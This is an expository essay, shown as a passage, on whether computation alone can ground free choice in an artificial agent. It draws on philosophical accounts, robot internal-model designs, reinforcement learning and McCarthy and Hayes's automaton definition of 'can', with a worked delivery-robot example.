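# Can Computation Alone Ground Free Choice Among Possible Futures in an Artificial Agent?

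## What is being asked, and what free will is said to require

Free will is a kind of control an agent has over its own choices and actions. Philosophers have argued for about two thousand years about what this control consists of and whether human beings have it. Some now ask the same question about machines. Suppose a program lists the moves open to it, predicts where each would lead, scores the results against a goal and carries out the move with the best score. A chess computer does roughly this at every turn, and the question is whether such a program chooses freely.

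The biologist Keith Farnsworth (2017), in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, argued that a free agent must represent several possible futures and select among them, and that computers can do this without great difficulty. He thinks robots still lack free will because they do not make themselves. Others disagree with him from opposite sides. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sees no obstacle in principle to free will in a machine. The neuroscientists Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, hold that an ordinary digital computer could not have free will, whatever program it ran.

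### Determinism and the two demands

Much of the older dispute is about determinism, the thesis that the complete present state of the world and the laws of nature together allow exactly one future. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. Some incompatibilists conclude that nobody has free will, while others, called libertarians, conclude that we have it and that more than one future is possible.

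The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives the main argument for incompatibilism in Peter van Inwagen's words. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past. Neither of those is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either. Most philosophers resist this conclusion. List cites a survey of the profession in which almost 60% called themselves compatibilists.

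An ordinary deterministic program, started twice from the same state with the same input, will do the same thing both times. We can know this without a theory of the universe, and it holds even if the underlying physics involves chance.

The idea of free will contains two distinct requirements. The agent must be able to do otherwise than it does, and it must be the source of what it does. These are usually called "leeway" and "sourcehood", as in *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will*. An agent whose behaviour depended on a random event in its brain would have leeway of a sort, but few people would call the agent the source of that behaviour.

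Martin Luther is a common example on the other side. When his judges told him to reaffirm or renounce his criticism of the Church, he reaffirmed it and allegedly added that he could do no other. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took this to be a free act without an alternative, but List thinks Luther could have recanted and was not prepared to sacrifice his values to do so.

Both demands apply to the program that picks its best move. Could it have picked a different move, given its scoring rule? Is the selection its own if somebody else wrote the rule?

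### Strawson's Basic Argument

Sourcehood, if one presses the demand far enough, seems to be out of everyone's reach. The philosopher Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, calls the reasoning behind this the Basic Argument. He gives a very short version in a later chapter, *The Bounds of Freedom*, which in paraphrase has four sentences:

1. What you do, in the situation you are in, results from the way you are.
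2. To be ultimately responsible for what you do, you would therefore have to be ultimately responsible for the way you are.
3. Nobody can be ultimately responsible for the way they are.
4. So nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do.

The argument depends mostly on the third sentence, which Strawson defends with a regress. To be responsible for your mental make-up, you would have to have chosen it, consciously and for reasons, and not merely caused it. But choosing for reasons takes principles of choice (preferences, values, ideals), so you would already need a set of these, P1, before you began. To be responsible for P1, you would have to have chosen it too, in the light of some earlier set P2, and so on without end. Chance does not solve the problem, since an agent is no more responsible for a random event in its history than for its heredity. The argument therefore holds whether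 determinism is true or false.

Strawson explains "ultimate" responsibility as the kind that would at least make sense of the idea that people could be justly punished in hell or rewarded in heaven. Compatibilists commonly reply that a normal adult who acts under no compulsion is responsible enough for praise and blame, and that the word "ultimate" adds nothing. In *The Bounds of Freedom*, Strawson grants that this is true of an important sense of responsibility, but he denies that this sense is the only one.

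For a program, the regress ends almost immediately with a designer who supplied the first principles of choice. But a person's first principles came from heredity and upbringing, so the argument does not by itself distinguish people from machines. Farnsworth takes the argument to show that an agent with deep free will must be responsible for shaping its own form, which is one of his reasons for requiring that the agent construct itself.

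### States, rules and machines

The basic elements of computation are states and rules for changing them. A state is the condition of a system at a given moment, including whatever its past has left behind that still bears on what it will do. A transition rule gives the next state for each combination of present state and input. Farnsworth uses two functions, *U* for the system's next state and *W* for its next response:

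next state = *U*(present state, present stimulus)

next response = *W*(present state, present stimulus)

The system's history affects its behavior only through its present state. Two different pasts lead to the same state if they leave the system disposed to respond in the same way from then on, so a finite description can replace an endless record of past stimuli.

A finite automaton is a system with a finite number of states and rules of this kind. A switch is the simplest case, with two states and a signal that flips it from one to the other. In a deterministic automaton, each combination of state and input leads to exactly one next state.

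A Turing machine adds memory. Harvey Mudd College's *Turing Machines* describes it as a deterministic finite automaton controlling a head that reads and writes on an infinite tape. At each step, the automaton's state and the symbol under the head together determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example with two states. In the first, the machine writes 0, moves one square right and switches to the second state. In the second, it writes 1, moves one square right and switches back. On a blank tape, it writes 010101 and continues the pattern endlessly.

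Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that for every computable problem, some Turing machine computes it. If predicting and scoring possible futures is computable, some Turing machine can do it. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes a universal machine, which reads the rules of any other machine from its tape and reproduces that machine's output. A general-purpose computer runs different programs in much the same way.

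The same paper distinguishes "automatic machines", the only kind Turing dealt with, from "choice machines", which he mentioned briefly. An automatic machine's present configuration (its state plus the scanned symbol) completely determines its next move. A choice machine sometimes reaches an ambiguous configuration and cannot go on until an external operator makes an arbitrary choice, so any choosing in Turing's 1936 scheme came from outside the machine.

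None of these definitions refers to a material. Farnsworth remarks that the same digital computer could be made of semiconductor junctions or of water pipes and valves. A purely computational structure is an organisation of states and rules for changing them, described without regard to the material that implements it.

### Necessary and sufficient computation

Computation is *necessary* for choice if nothing can choose without computing. It is *sufficient* if anything that carries out the right computation thereby chooses, whatever it is made of and whoever built it. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence that computation is necessary is not evidence that it is sufficient. Much of the disagreement about machines is over whether computation is sufficient as well as necessary.

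Farnsworth holds that computation is necessary for free will but not sufficient. A free agent has to calculate possible futures and evaluate them, which a small set of Turing machines could in principle do, and he sketches a "free-will machine" along these lines. But the agent must also have organisational closure, meaning that its parts and processes produce and maintain one another, as they do in organisms but not in present robots.

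*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026), an engineering paper, gives a definition that comes much closer to sufficiency. It defines free will as an agent's ability to make its own choice from alternatives it has assembled itself, without interference from other agents. A program that generated and ranked its own plans would seem to qualify.

List also allows that computation could be enough for free will. On his account, free will belongs to the choice-making system that the hardware implements, so what the hardware is made of doesn't rule it out. But he thinks we should attribute free will to a system only if viewing it as a chooser explains its behaviour clearly better than we could without that view. The chess computer doesn't meet this condition, because we can describe it equally well as a rule that maps each board position to the next.

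Tononi and colleagues deny that computation alone is sufficient for free choice. They start from integrated information theory, a theory of what consciousness is and which physical systems have it, and conclude that a computer could reproduce the functions of a brain without being the cause of anything it did.

### Three lists of requirements

Each of these three accounts lists what free will requires. The table groups these requirements by subject. The labels R1 to R6 are Farnsworth's.

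| Subject | Farnsworth | List | Tononi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chooser | R1: there is a self to do the determining | Intentional agency: the entity acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires | Consciousness |
| The options | R2: more than one option has a non-zero probability of being enacted. R4: the options come from an internal model of the self, which can calculate the future states that would follow from each response | Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action the entity could take | Alternatives: the agent can envisage several courses of action |
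| The selection | R3: there is an internal means of choosing that is not merely random. R5: the choice evaluates the options by an internally generated goal | No separate condition | Reasons: the agent can choose on the basis of reasons. Decision: the agent can decide on an action and intend it |
| Levels of goal | R6: for "deep" free will, the agent has at least two nested levels of choice and goal | No condition | No condition |
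| The action | No number, but the agent must be able to enact its choice in physical reality | Causal control: the entity's intentional states are the difference-making causes of its actions | Control: the agent can cause, control and execute the action |

List presents his three conditions as jointly necessary and sufficient, perhaps after some fine-tuning. In Farnsworth's list of six, by contrast, R4 and R5 spell out what R3 involves, and R6 applies only to deep free will, the freedom to determine what one wills as well as to act on it. Farnsworth counts the levels of goal-setting embodied in an agent and calls the number will-nestedness, *N*. The mechanism that steers a bacterium towards sugar, with settings it cannot adjust, has an *N* of 1, while deep free will requires an *N* of 2.

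Tononi and colleagues explain their requirements with cases that each lack one. A driver absorbed in music on an empty highway is conscious and in control of the car but has no alternatives in mind. A thoroughly indoctrinated person may see alternatives but pick one almost by reflex, without weighing reasons. If somebody triggers a voter's decision by directing a strong magnetic field at the voter's brain, the decision is not the voter's own. A drinker who resolves to stop but gives way to an overwhelming urge has decided without having control.

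The accounts describe selection in similar ways. In each, the agent faces several options, assesses them against what it wants or values, and acts on the result. List finds this pattern in intentional explanations generally, as when political scientists explain a vote by the voter's preferences among the parties. He allows the assessment to be anything from slow deliberation to instinct. Farnsworth describes it as a calculation over predicted states.

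There is less agreement about options than the table may suggest. Farnsworth's R2 requires that more than one option could really come about, which a deterministic program appears to rule out. He relies on earlier work by List to argue that an agent can meet this condition even if the underlying physics is deterministic. For Tononi and colleagues, the agent must be conscious of having a choice, and it would not matter whether two physical paths were open.

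The accounts differ most over what the chooser must be. Farnsworth holds that only a system with organisational closure satisfies R1, and the words "internally generated" in R5 impose the same condition. People gathered the materials for a Mars rover, assembled it and programmed its goal, so he regards the rover as an extension of them, a tool like a very sophisticated hammer. List has no such requirement. He points out that if free will required control over everything that had shaped an agent's character, people would not have it either.

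The three accounts also disagree about consciousness. Tononi and colleagues hold that free will requires it. List thinks a being with no experiences could in principle meet his conditions, and Farnsworth also finds that consciousness does not seem to be required. Some of this disagreement comes from the accounts' different aims. List wants a notion of free will that is useful for explaining behaviour and in the courts, whereas Tononi and colleagues want free will "in a genuine sense" and regard a merely practical freedom as a substitute for it.

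## How a machine represents possible futures and selects one

Farnsworth requires an agent to have an internal model that calculates the outcome of each possible response, and a goal by which it picks among the outcomes. He combines the two in the diagram of his "free-will machine". The machine is hypothetical, but engineers have built robots and programs with similar parts, which give a fair idea of what such a design can do and where it fails.

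### From sensors to action

The two functions that describe any automaton also describe this one. With *Q*(*t*) for the agent's state at time *t*, *S*(*t*) for the stimulus it receives and *R* for its response, Farnsworth writes:

*R*(*t*+1) = *W*(*Q*(*t*), *S*(*t*))

*Q*(*t*+1) = *U*(*Q*(*t*), *S*(*t*))

Here *Q* stands for the agent's whole history of stimuli. Farnsworth suggests framing Strawson's Basic Argument in terms of this history, because a system's response generally depends on conditions that predate it.

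Following the automata theorist Edward Moore, he assumes that a finite number of states is enough, where each state represents all the histories that have the same later effects. A robot that can distinguish 100 battery levels, 50 places and whether it is carrying a parcel has 100 × 50 × 2 = 10,000 states, however long it runs, while the number of possible histories multiplies at every step. A battery at 15% counts as the same state whether it drained during a steep climb or over a week in the cold, unless the robot's later responses would differ. If an old battery drains faster and the program takes account of this, the states in *Q* must also include battery age.

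*W* settles only which response follows from which state and stimulus, and even a thermostat has a *W*. The free-will machine gets from state to response in a particular way:

1. Sensors convert conditions inside and outside the agent into signals, which give the current *Q* and *S*.
2. A Turing machine labelled TM1 holds the self-model, a representation of the agent and the relevant parts of its surroundings. From *Q* and *S* it works out the set of responses the agent can make now.
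3. Another Turing machine, TM2, takes these responses and computes the futures they would lead to at some later time *t* + *n*.
4. A finite automaton, the selector, compares the represented futures by the agent's goal and picks the best one. That future points back to the response that leads to it.
5. The agent carries out the response. This changes the agent and its surroundings, the sensors supply a new *Q* and *S*, and the cycle starts again.

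TM2 must compute at least two futures for there to be a choice, and there is no upper limit. If two futures are equally good, the agent is indifferent, and the design has no rule for breaking the tie. TM1 and TM2 are Turing machines because they need memory. In an unchanging environment, a finite automaton with a small record of past rewards could find the best response, but if the environment changes, the agent needs such a record for each condition it might meet.

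Farnsworth gives the sensors a larger role than the list suggests. A sensor turns a physical influence into a signal, and he argues that this frees the agent from the cause and effect of its surroundings, so that its responses can become optional. This seems too strong, because even after a battery gauge turns a chemical condition into a number, that number and the robot's state together determine the next response, as the equation for *W* shows. The sensor does give the agent a signal it can store, compare with others and use in a prediction before it acts.

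### A delivery robot with a low battery

Suppose a delivery robot is carrying a parcel and has 15% of its charge left. The address is at the top of a hill, and there is a charging point nearby. The sensors supply the battery level, the robot's position and the time. TM1 holds the self-model, which describes a robot of a certain weight that has a parcel and can drive, dock and stand still. From this, TM1 lists three options: deliver now, charge first and then deliver, or wait in case somebody collects the parcel.

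TM2 holds the rules for working out consequences, such as how much power the hill takes, how long charging lasts and how often people come by. It supplies the probabilities in the table. The selector holds the objective function, which gives a punctual delivery a value of 1, a late one 0.8 and a failed one 0. An option's score is its probability of success multiplied by the value of that success.

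| Option | If it succeeds | Chance | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver now | The parcel arrives on time | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Charge first | The parcel arrives late | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| Wait | Somebody collects the parcel, late | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The highest score is 0.76, so the robot charges.

The delivery robot's selector has to score each of the three options across all its represented futures, because each option has two, success and failure. If the selector instead picked the best of the six futures, the one in which the parcel arrives on time, it would send the robot uphill with a 40% chance of failure. In Farnsworth's simplest version, the selector can pick the best future and choose the response that leads to it, because each response has only one future.

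The robot charges because of both its predictions and its goal. If a fuller battery raised its chance of delivering now above 0.76, it would set off at once. With the same battery and predictions, it would also set off at once if a late parcel were worth 0.63 or less, since 0.95 × 0.63 is just under 0.60. The example leaves open whether these values are in any sense the robot's own, and whether it could really have delivered the parcel without charging first.

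### Simulating the next action

In *Robots with Internal Models*, the roboticist Winfield (2014) proposed a "consequence engine" built around a simulator of the kind engineers use to test control programs before trying them on real hardware. The simulator contains a world model (terrain, walls, holes, people, other robots) and a robot model (the robot's own sensors and motors). A copy of the robot's control program drives the robot model, so the simulated robot reacts as the real one would. A tracking system matches the simulation to the robot's surroundings.

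For each possible next action, the consequence engine's simulator starts from the present situation, runs the action for a fixed period, records the result and resets. In Winfield's example, a robot has a wall on its left and a deep hole straight ahead. Going left ends in a collision after 5 cm, and going ahead takes the robot 10 cm and into the hole. Going right takes it 20 cm safely, while standing still is safe but makes no progress. The engine's evaluator removes the two dangerous actions, and the robot's ordinary controller then chooses between the remaining two. It chooses to go right because that brings the robot closer to its destination.

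An extended version grades danger from 0 to 10 and includes people. Suppose a person is walking towards the hole. If the robot stands still, it is safe (0) but the person falls in (10). If it moves into the person's path, they collide at low speed, which counts as 4 for both. Given these same predictions, a rule that puts the robot's safety first keeps it still, while a rule that puts the person's safety first picks the collision. The engine is deterministic, so the same situation always produces the same list of actions. Winfield considers this an advantage because it may allow engineers to check the system formally.

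Winfield (2015) gives figures for a version that runs on small wheeled robots called e-pucks. The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time. Twice a second, the engine tests 30 possible next actions, looking 10 seconds (0.7 metres) ahead. This adds up to 300 simulated seconds, which take the full half second to compute. In one experiment, a robot had to get down a corridor quickly without hitting other robots that stood in for people. According to Robohub's *Simulation based internal models for safer robots*, the engine reduced the "danger ratio" from an average of about 20% to zero. The trips became slightly longer, and the robot ran 8 to 10 simulations per time step.

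In *On internal models consequence engines and Popperian creatures*, Winfield classes the e-puck as an artificial "Popperian creature", Dennett's term for a creature that can try out actions in an internal model and discard the bad ones before acting. Dennett's "Skinnerian" creatures learn only by acting and seeing what happens.

### Recalling and recombining experience

A consequence engine needs a simulator with the physics already in it. *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (Briegel and De las Cuevas, 2013) describes an agent that starts with much less. It stores a network of "clips", short fragments of remembered or invented experience made up of perceptions and actions. A new perception activates the matching clip, which activates a neighbouring clip with a certain probability, starting a random walk through memory. The walk ends when it reaches a clip that triggers an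 action.

They illustrate this with a game. An attacker moves along a wall with doors in it and shows a symbol before each move, such as a left arrow. A defending robot has to reach the correct door before the attacker, without knowing at first what the symbols mean. Initially, the left arrow leads to "go left" and "go right" with equal probability. Each success adds 1 to the weight of the link that produced it, and the probability of a link is its weight divided by the total weight of the links leaving that clip. If both links start with a weight of 1, three successes for "go left" raise its probability to 4/5, provided the robot forgets nothing.

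Links also carry tags, called "emotions" in the paper, which record whether the move succeeded last time. They allow the agent to reflect. If the walk arrives at a move without a good tag, it returns to the start and tries again, up to *R* rounds in all (*R* is a number here, not a response), after which the agent has to act. Let *p* be the probability of reaching the successful move in a single round. If that move already has its good tag, the probability that the agent ends up making it is:

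*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*R*

With *p* = 0.6, one round gives 0.6 and three rounds give about 0.94. The agent makes better use of what is already in its memory, without learning anything between rounds.

In *On machine creativity and the notion of free will*, Briegel (2018) finds a primitive kind of freedom in such an agent, partly because it can recall a memory without acting on it. The sea slug *Aplysia* also learns, but only by changing its reflexes, and a stimulus still leads straight to a movement. Briegel also gives chance an important role.

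The simplest version of projective simulation probably does not represent futures at all. In the game, the walk goes from an arrow to a move tagged with how that move turned out before, and nothing in the network represents the attacker arriving at a particular door. Longer chains of clips come closer to prediction, because sequences that were frequent in the past will also be frequent in the simulation. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024), a later design, adds an explicit world model, separate from the network that selects actions. This model gives the probability of each next state for each action, which is what TM2 has to supply.

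### Planning several steps ahead

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. In model-based reinforcement learning, it also learns a world model and uses it to plan. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an approximation, with limited error, of the transition function *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), which gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.

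*Free Will Belief as a Consequence of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rehn, 2021) describes planning as running the agent's model forward to search for good sequences of actions without performing them. The agent uses this search to estimate an "action value" for each available action, which is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. The simplest rule is to take the action with the highest value. The delivery robot decides to charge in this way. Charging earns nothing in itself and scores 0.76 only because the prediction includes the delivery that follows. The robot would have no reason to dock if the simulation stopped after 10 seconds.

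An agent can also use the model to evaluate its past actions, though this is not part of the free-will machine. After a success, the agent has to work out which of its many actions mattered, which it can do by simulating what would have happened if it had acted differently. Rehn, who assumes that people lack free will, thinks this explains why they believe in it, because efficient learners have to represent themselves as able to have made other choices.

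Farnsworth's diagram shows the self-model, the predictor and the selector as separate boxes, but a working program need not separate them. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that researchers use "world model" for anything from a predictor of the next state to a system that generates future observations and actions together. A single predictive model can serve as both the world model and the policy, the rule that maps situations to actions.

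| Design | What it stores | What it simulates | How it selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farnsworth's free-will machine | A self-model and a way to predict consequences | The futures that would follow each listed response | The future that best meets the goal |
| Winfield's consequence engine | A simulator with models of the robot and its surroundings | Each next action, for a fixed time | Removes unsafe actions; the controller picks from the rest |
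| Projective simulation | Clips of experience, with weighted and tagged links | Chains of remembered or invented clips | Acts on a move with a good tag, or on any move in the last round |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | Learned transition probabilities and rewards | Sequences of actions and the states they lead to | The action with the highest expected reward |

### The same behaviour from a table

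The delivery robot could behave as it does without any of this machinery. An engineer could run the free-will machine once for every combination of state and stimulus and store each response in a table. A robot that looks up its responses in this table has the same *W* as the original. With 15% charge, a parcel and a hill ahead, it finds the entry "charge" and charges. An observer could tell the two robots apart only by how long they take to respond. But the table contains nothing about what would have happened on the hill, so the robot that uses it does not represent possible futures.

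On Farnsworth's account, only the robot that plans meets the requirement of having an internal model. How a machine arrives at its responses therefore matters as well as the responses. But it is fair to ask what the representation adds if the behaviour is the same.

A planning robot needs much less storage than one that looks up its actions in a table. With 10,000 states and 1,000 possible stimuli, the table needs 10 million entries, while the rules for power use and charging time might fit on a page. The planning robot also adapts when something changes. If its owner lowers the value of a late delivery from 0.8 to 0.6, charging scores only 0.57 and the robot sets off at once. The table still contains "charge" until somebody recomputes it, so the two robots behave identically only while the goal stays the same.

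Richens and colleagues prove that any policy that does well enough on a wide range of multi-step goals contains a world model, whatever its inner workings. This would apply even to a version of the table that took the goal as an input and had a set of entries for every goal. They extract the model by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, to estimate the chance that the robot gets up the hill on 15% charge, we give it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways over 20 attempts, by succeeding at most *k* times or by succeeding more than *k* times, and require its first action to show which one it is pursuing. A competent agent pursues the likelier one. If we repeat this with different values of *k*, the point at which the agent switches gives an estimate of the chance.

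The estimate improves with longer goals and better agents. Let *n* be the largest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle, and suppose that its probability of success is never less than (1 − *δ*) times the best possible. The error in estimating a transition probability *P* is then at most:

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

For *P* = 0.6, *n* = 101 and a perfect agent (*δ* = 0), this is about 0.07. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can observe only in part. It also showed that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

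A table that handled every goal would therefore hold a good deal of information about the hill. But looking up an action would still differ from planning one. Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem shows only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. They also prove that an agent that only has to reach goals in its next step can be perfect without containing any information about transition probabilities. And they criticise the older "good regulator theorem", which people often cite to show that whatever controls a system must be a model of it. The "model" in that theorem could be a rule that assigns the same action to every state.

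An engineer can detect the difference by changing the mechanism. If the engineer raises the planning robot's predicted chance of getting up the hill from 0.6 to 0.8 and leaves the battery alone, the robot sets off uphill instead of charging. The future it rejects when it charges therefore helps explain its behavior, because it charges only as long as that future scores less than 0.76. The table has no such figure to change. The engineer could replace the entry "charge" with "deliver", but that would change the response itself rather than a consideration behind it.

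### Missing options, wrong predictions and limited time

The selector can only pick from the responses that TM1 lists. Suppose the delivery robot could hand its parcel to another robot with a full battery, for a score of 0.9. If the self-model doesn't include handing things over, the robot charges, and comparing the scores doesn't reveal the mistake. The list may also contain no acceptable option. Winfield's evaluator may rate every action unsafe and leave the controller with nothing to choose from, which is one reason he suggests grading the danger, so that the robot can take the least unsafe action.

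Briegel and De las Cuevas show how an agent might add a new move to its own list. In a two-dimensional version of their game, the defender could move left, right, up or down, and the attacker then began to move diagonally, up and to the right. Going right or going up each earned a reward of 1, so the links to both grew stronger. When they passed a threshold, the agent merged the two clips into a new one that ran both motors at once. This move earned a reward of 4, and the agent gradually came to favour it. However, the programmers set the limits on what the agent can invent, because they wrote the merging rule, which allows "right" to combine with "up" but not with "left".

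Winfield notes that predictions can go wrong because sensors miss an object, the simulation differs from reality, or the simulation stops before the danger occurs. His design limits the damage. If the engine marks a safe action as unsafe, the robot is more cautious than it needs to be, and if it marks an unsafe action as safe, the robot does no worse than it would have done without the engine. The free-will machine has no independent controller behind it, so an error in TM2 directly affects its choice. Predictions are particularly weak for rare events because, as Richens and colleagues note, an imperfect agent, or one with a short horizon, may never have had to learn about low-probability transitions.

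Other agents are harder to predict than hills because a robot's forecast can go out of date as soon as another agent acts on its own. Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* describes two robots, each with its own internal simulation, that approached each other like people on a pavement. Sometimes both moved to the same side, as pedestrians do.

The third constraint is time. Winfield cites a humanoid robot whose internal simulation ran at about a quarter of real time, so it took four seconds to predict one second. Planning more actions ahead also multiplies the number of sequences to simulate. With 30 possible actions there are 900 sequences of two, and simulating all of them for 10 seconds each would take 15 seconds at the speed of the e-pucks' simulator. Simulating all 27,000 sequences of three would take seven and a half minutes.

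Too much deliberation can also make an agent worse at its task. Briegel and De las Cuevas gave their defender a deadline, representing the time the attacker needed to reach the next door. They also linked the clips of similar symbols, so that a blue arrow could remind the agent of a red one whose meaning it had already learned. Strong links helped at first, but later the agent became what they call "busy with itself". It spent so long jumping back and forth between the two memories that it often missed the deadline, and its performance fell sharply.

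A machine with limited time needs a way to decide when to start simulating, how far ahead to look and when to stop. Winfield suggests starting only when the sensors detect a possible hazard, and leaves open how far ahead the machine should look. A planner could in principle treat "think longer" and "act now" as two more options and score them like the rest. But scoring them also takes time, so at some point the machine has to follow a rule it has not evaluated.

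## What a deterministic program can be said to be able to do

The delivery robot with 15% of its charge left will recharge before delivering. Its program is deterministic, so it would do the same whenever it was in that state with those sensor readings. Yet its self-model lists "deliver now" among the things it can do. The list looks false, but the robot could not plan without it.

*Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) presents free will as a problem that a programmer faces. An intelligent program has to decide what to do by comparing the results of the actions open to it, so it needs an exact sense of "can" in which even a deterministic machine has alternatives.

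### Cutting the output lines

McCarthy and Hayes describe the world as a system of finite automata that send one another signals. One automaton might stand for a robot's controller and another for everything around it. To find out what an automaton can do, we disconnect its output lines and feed our own signals into the rest of the system. If some sequence of signals would eventually produce a certain condition, the automaton can bring that condition about. They write this as *can*(*p*, *π*, *s*), where *p* is the automaton, *π* the condition and *s* the situation. The signals that *p* would actually have sent don't affect the result.

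Their own example has three automata, but two are enough to show how it works. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the states of the two automata, both 0 at the start, and let *s*₁ be the signal from the first to the second:

*a*₁(*t*+1) = *a*₁(*t*) + 1

*s*₁(*t*) = 2 if *a*₁(*t*) = 0, and otherwise 1

*a*₂(*t*+1) = *a*₂(*t*) + *s*₁(*t*)

| Time | Signal sent by the first automaton | State of the second | Signal fed in after the cut | State of the second |
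|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Without intervention, the second automaton goes from state 0 to state 2 and then to ever higher states, so it is never in state 1. If we cut the line from the first automaton and feed in a 1 at the start, the second goes to state 1. The first automaton can therefore put the second in state 1, although it never will. McCarthy (2000), in *Free Will – Even for Robots*, compares this to the sentence "I can, but I won't", which he credits to four-year-old Sarah McCarthy.

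The test can also show that an automaton is unable to do something. If we cut the third automaton's line in the original example instead, the first automaton still sends its 2 at the start. The third can add to the second's state but not subtract from it, so no signal it sends can bring the second back down to 1. The third automaton therefore cannot put the second in state 1.

To determine whether the delivery robot can deliver now, we cut the lines between its controller and its motors. It can if some sequence of motor commands would get the parcel up the hill on the present charge. Whether it can depends on the battery and the hill, and the robot has only an estimate of 0.6. If the charge would have run out halfway, the robot could have set off but could not have delivered.

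The surroundings may also send unpredictable signals, and McCarthy and Hayes offer two definitions of "can" for this case. The stricter one requires a single sequence of outputs that works whatever signals arrive. The other allows the outputs to depend on what the automaton receives. Suppose a gate on the robot's route opens for one minute in every hour, at an unpredictable time. No fixed sequence of motor commands is certain to get the robot through, but a controller that watched the gate would succeed. The robot can therefore pass the gate only under the second definition.

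### Where to make the cut

Under both definitions, what an automaton can do depends on its place in the system and not on what the automaton is like. If an engineer replaced the robot's controller with one that always kept the robot still, the new controller would also count as able to deliver the parcel, because the motors and the hill would be the same.

McCarthy and Hayes admit that this is counter-intuitive, and they make it less so by moving the cut further inside the agent. If we cut at a person's joints, the person can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would achieve it. If we cut at the nerves to the muscles, the person can no longer do that but can still ride a unicycle without having learned how. They then imagine an "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain, where the person's knowledge is. With the cut there, a person who doesn't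 know the President's secret telephone number cannot dial it, but can dial those particular digits. Even this cut doesn't account for somebody who says "I cannot go without saying goodbye" because a child would be hurt.

The delivery robot's abilities change in the same way. With the cut at its motors, the robot can hand its parcel to another robot if its body allows that. With the cut at the selector's output, it can do so only if the self-model lists handing over as an option. If we moved the cut further inwards to include the scores and the rule for comparing them, the robot could do only what it does. McCarthy and Hayes call that last notion "superfluous". They see no need to pick one best sense of "can", since people use several, sometimes in the same sentence.

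The answer also depends on how we divide the world into automata. McCarthy and Hayes imagine two Martians watching people meeting in a room. One treats each person as an automaton, while the other groups all the heads into one automaton and all the bodies into another. The first Martian can point out that a head interacts much more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and that after the meeting the heads separate from each other but stay with their bodies.

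They support this with a counting argument. Any automaton can be split on paper into two interacting parts, but for most automata the parts would have to exchange a very large number of different signals. The few that divide into parts exchanging few signals are very unlikely to do so in more than one way. They conclude that our usual division of the world into people and things is almost certainly objective. This is reasonable for a robot on a hill but less clear for a program that runs on several machines at once, because there may be no obvious boundary between the program and its surroundings.

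### Options that a robot knows about

In *Free Will – Even for Robots*, McCarthy separates what an agent can do from what it knows about this. The first, which he calls the external aspect of free will, covers everything that an agent *P* could bring about in a situation *s*:

*Poss*(*P*, *s*) = {*x* | *Can*(*P*, *x*, *s*)}

The introspective aspect is the agent's knowledge of what it can do. If the robot's map omits a back road to the address, that road adds to what the robot can do but not to what it knows it can do. McCarthy says that East Germany restricted its citizens' choices in the external sense, regardless of whether quantum mechanics or chaos theory left their brains undetermined.

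McCarthy ascribes no free will to a car and a little to a chess program, because the program lists its legal moves and scores them. But the program evaluates the moves one by one and represents very little about the set as a whole. Human players can see that a position is "cramped", meaning that few of the available moves avoid disaster, and they try to cramp their opponents. McCarthy wanted robots to reason about their options in this way too. A robot that found it had too few options could then act to have more next time, for example by charging whenever it passed a charging point.

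McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, presents a minimal version of the idea, in which the mechanism has two parts. The first works out the possible actions and their consequences, and the second picks the consequence the agent prefers and performs the action that leads to it. The first part uses a function *Result*(*a*, *s*), which gives the situation that follows if the agent does *a* in *s*. This function does not determine which action the agent will take. In McCarthy's example, greedy John can do A1, which leaves him with $2 million, or A2, which leaves him with $1 million. If we add that John prefers more money and does what he prefers, it follows that he does A1. The deterministic process that produces John's action includes a theory of results that covers both A1 and A2.

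By this standard, the delivery robot that plans has free will, but the one that looks up its responses in a table does not. McCarthy makes the same distinction between two programs for noughts and crosses that make identical moves. But he thinks behaviour can be evidence of what goes on inside. He proposed an experiment in which an ape pushes a lever left or right to knock a prize off a shelf. Six baffles then deflect the prize towards the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 64 arrangements. If practice on 32 of them enabled the ape to succeed on the other 32 without further trial and error, it would be reasonable to conclude that the ape could predict the bounces.

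### A decision the robot has not yet made

McCarthy and Hayes also explain why a program should consider actions it will not take. The program has not yet computed what it will do, so it may as well treat anything its outputs could achieve as open. Blum and Blum (2022), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, base their account of free will on the fact that computation takes time.

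Their robot has a "Conscious Turing Machine" for a brain. At each clock tick, its many processors compete to put a small piece of information into a short-term memory, which broadcasts the winning piece to all of them. In this model, a thought is conscious if the memory broadcasts it. Where the design calls for chance, the robot uses a pseudorandom generator (a fixed procedure whose output only looks random), so it can exist in a deterministic world.

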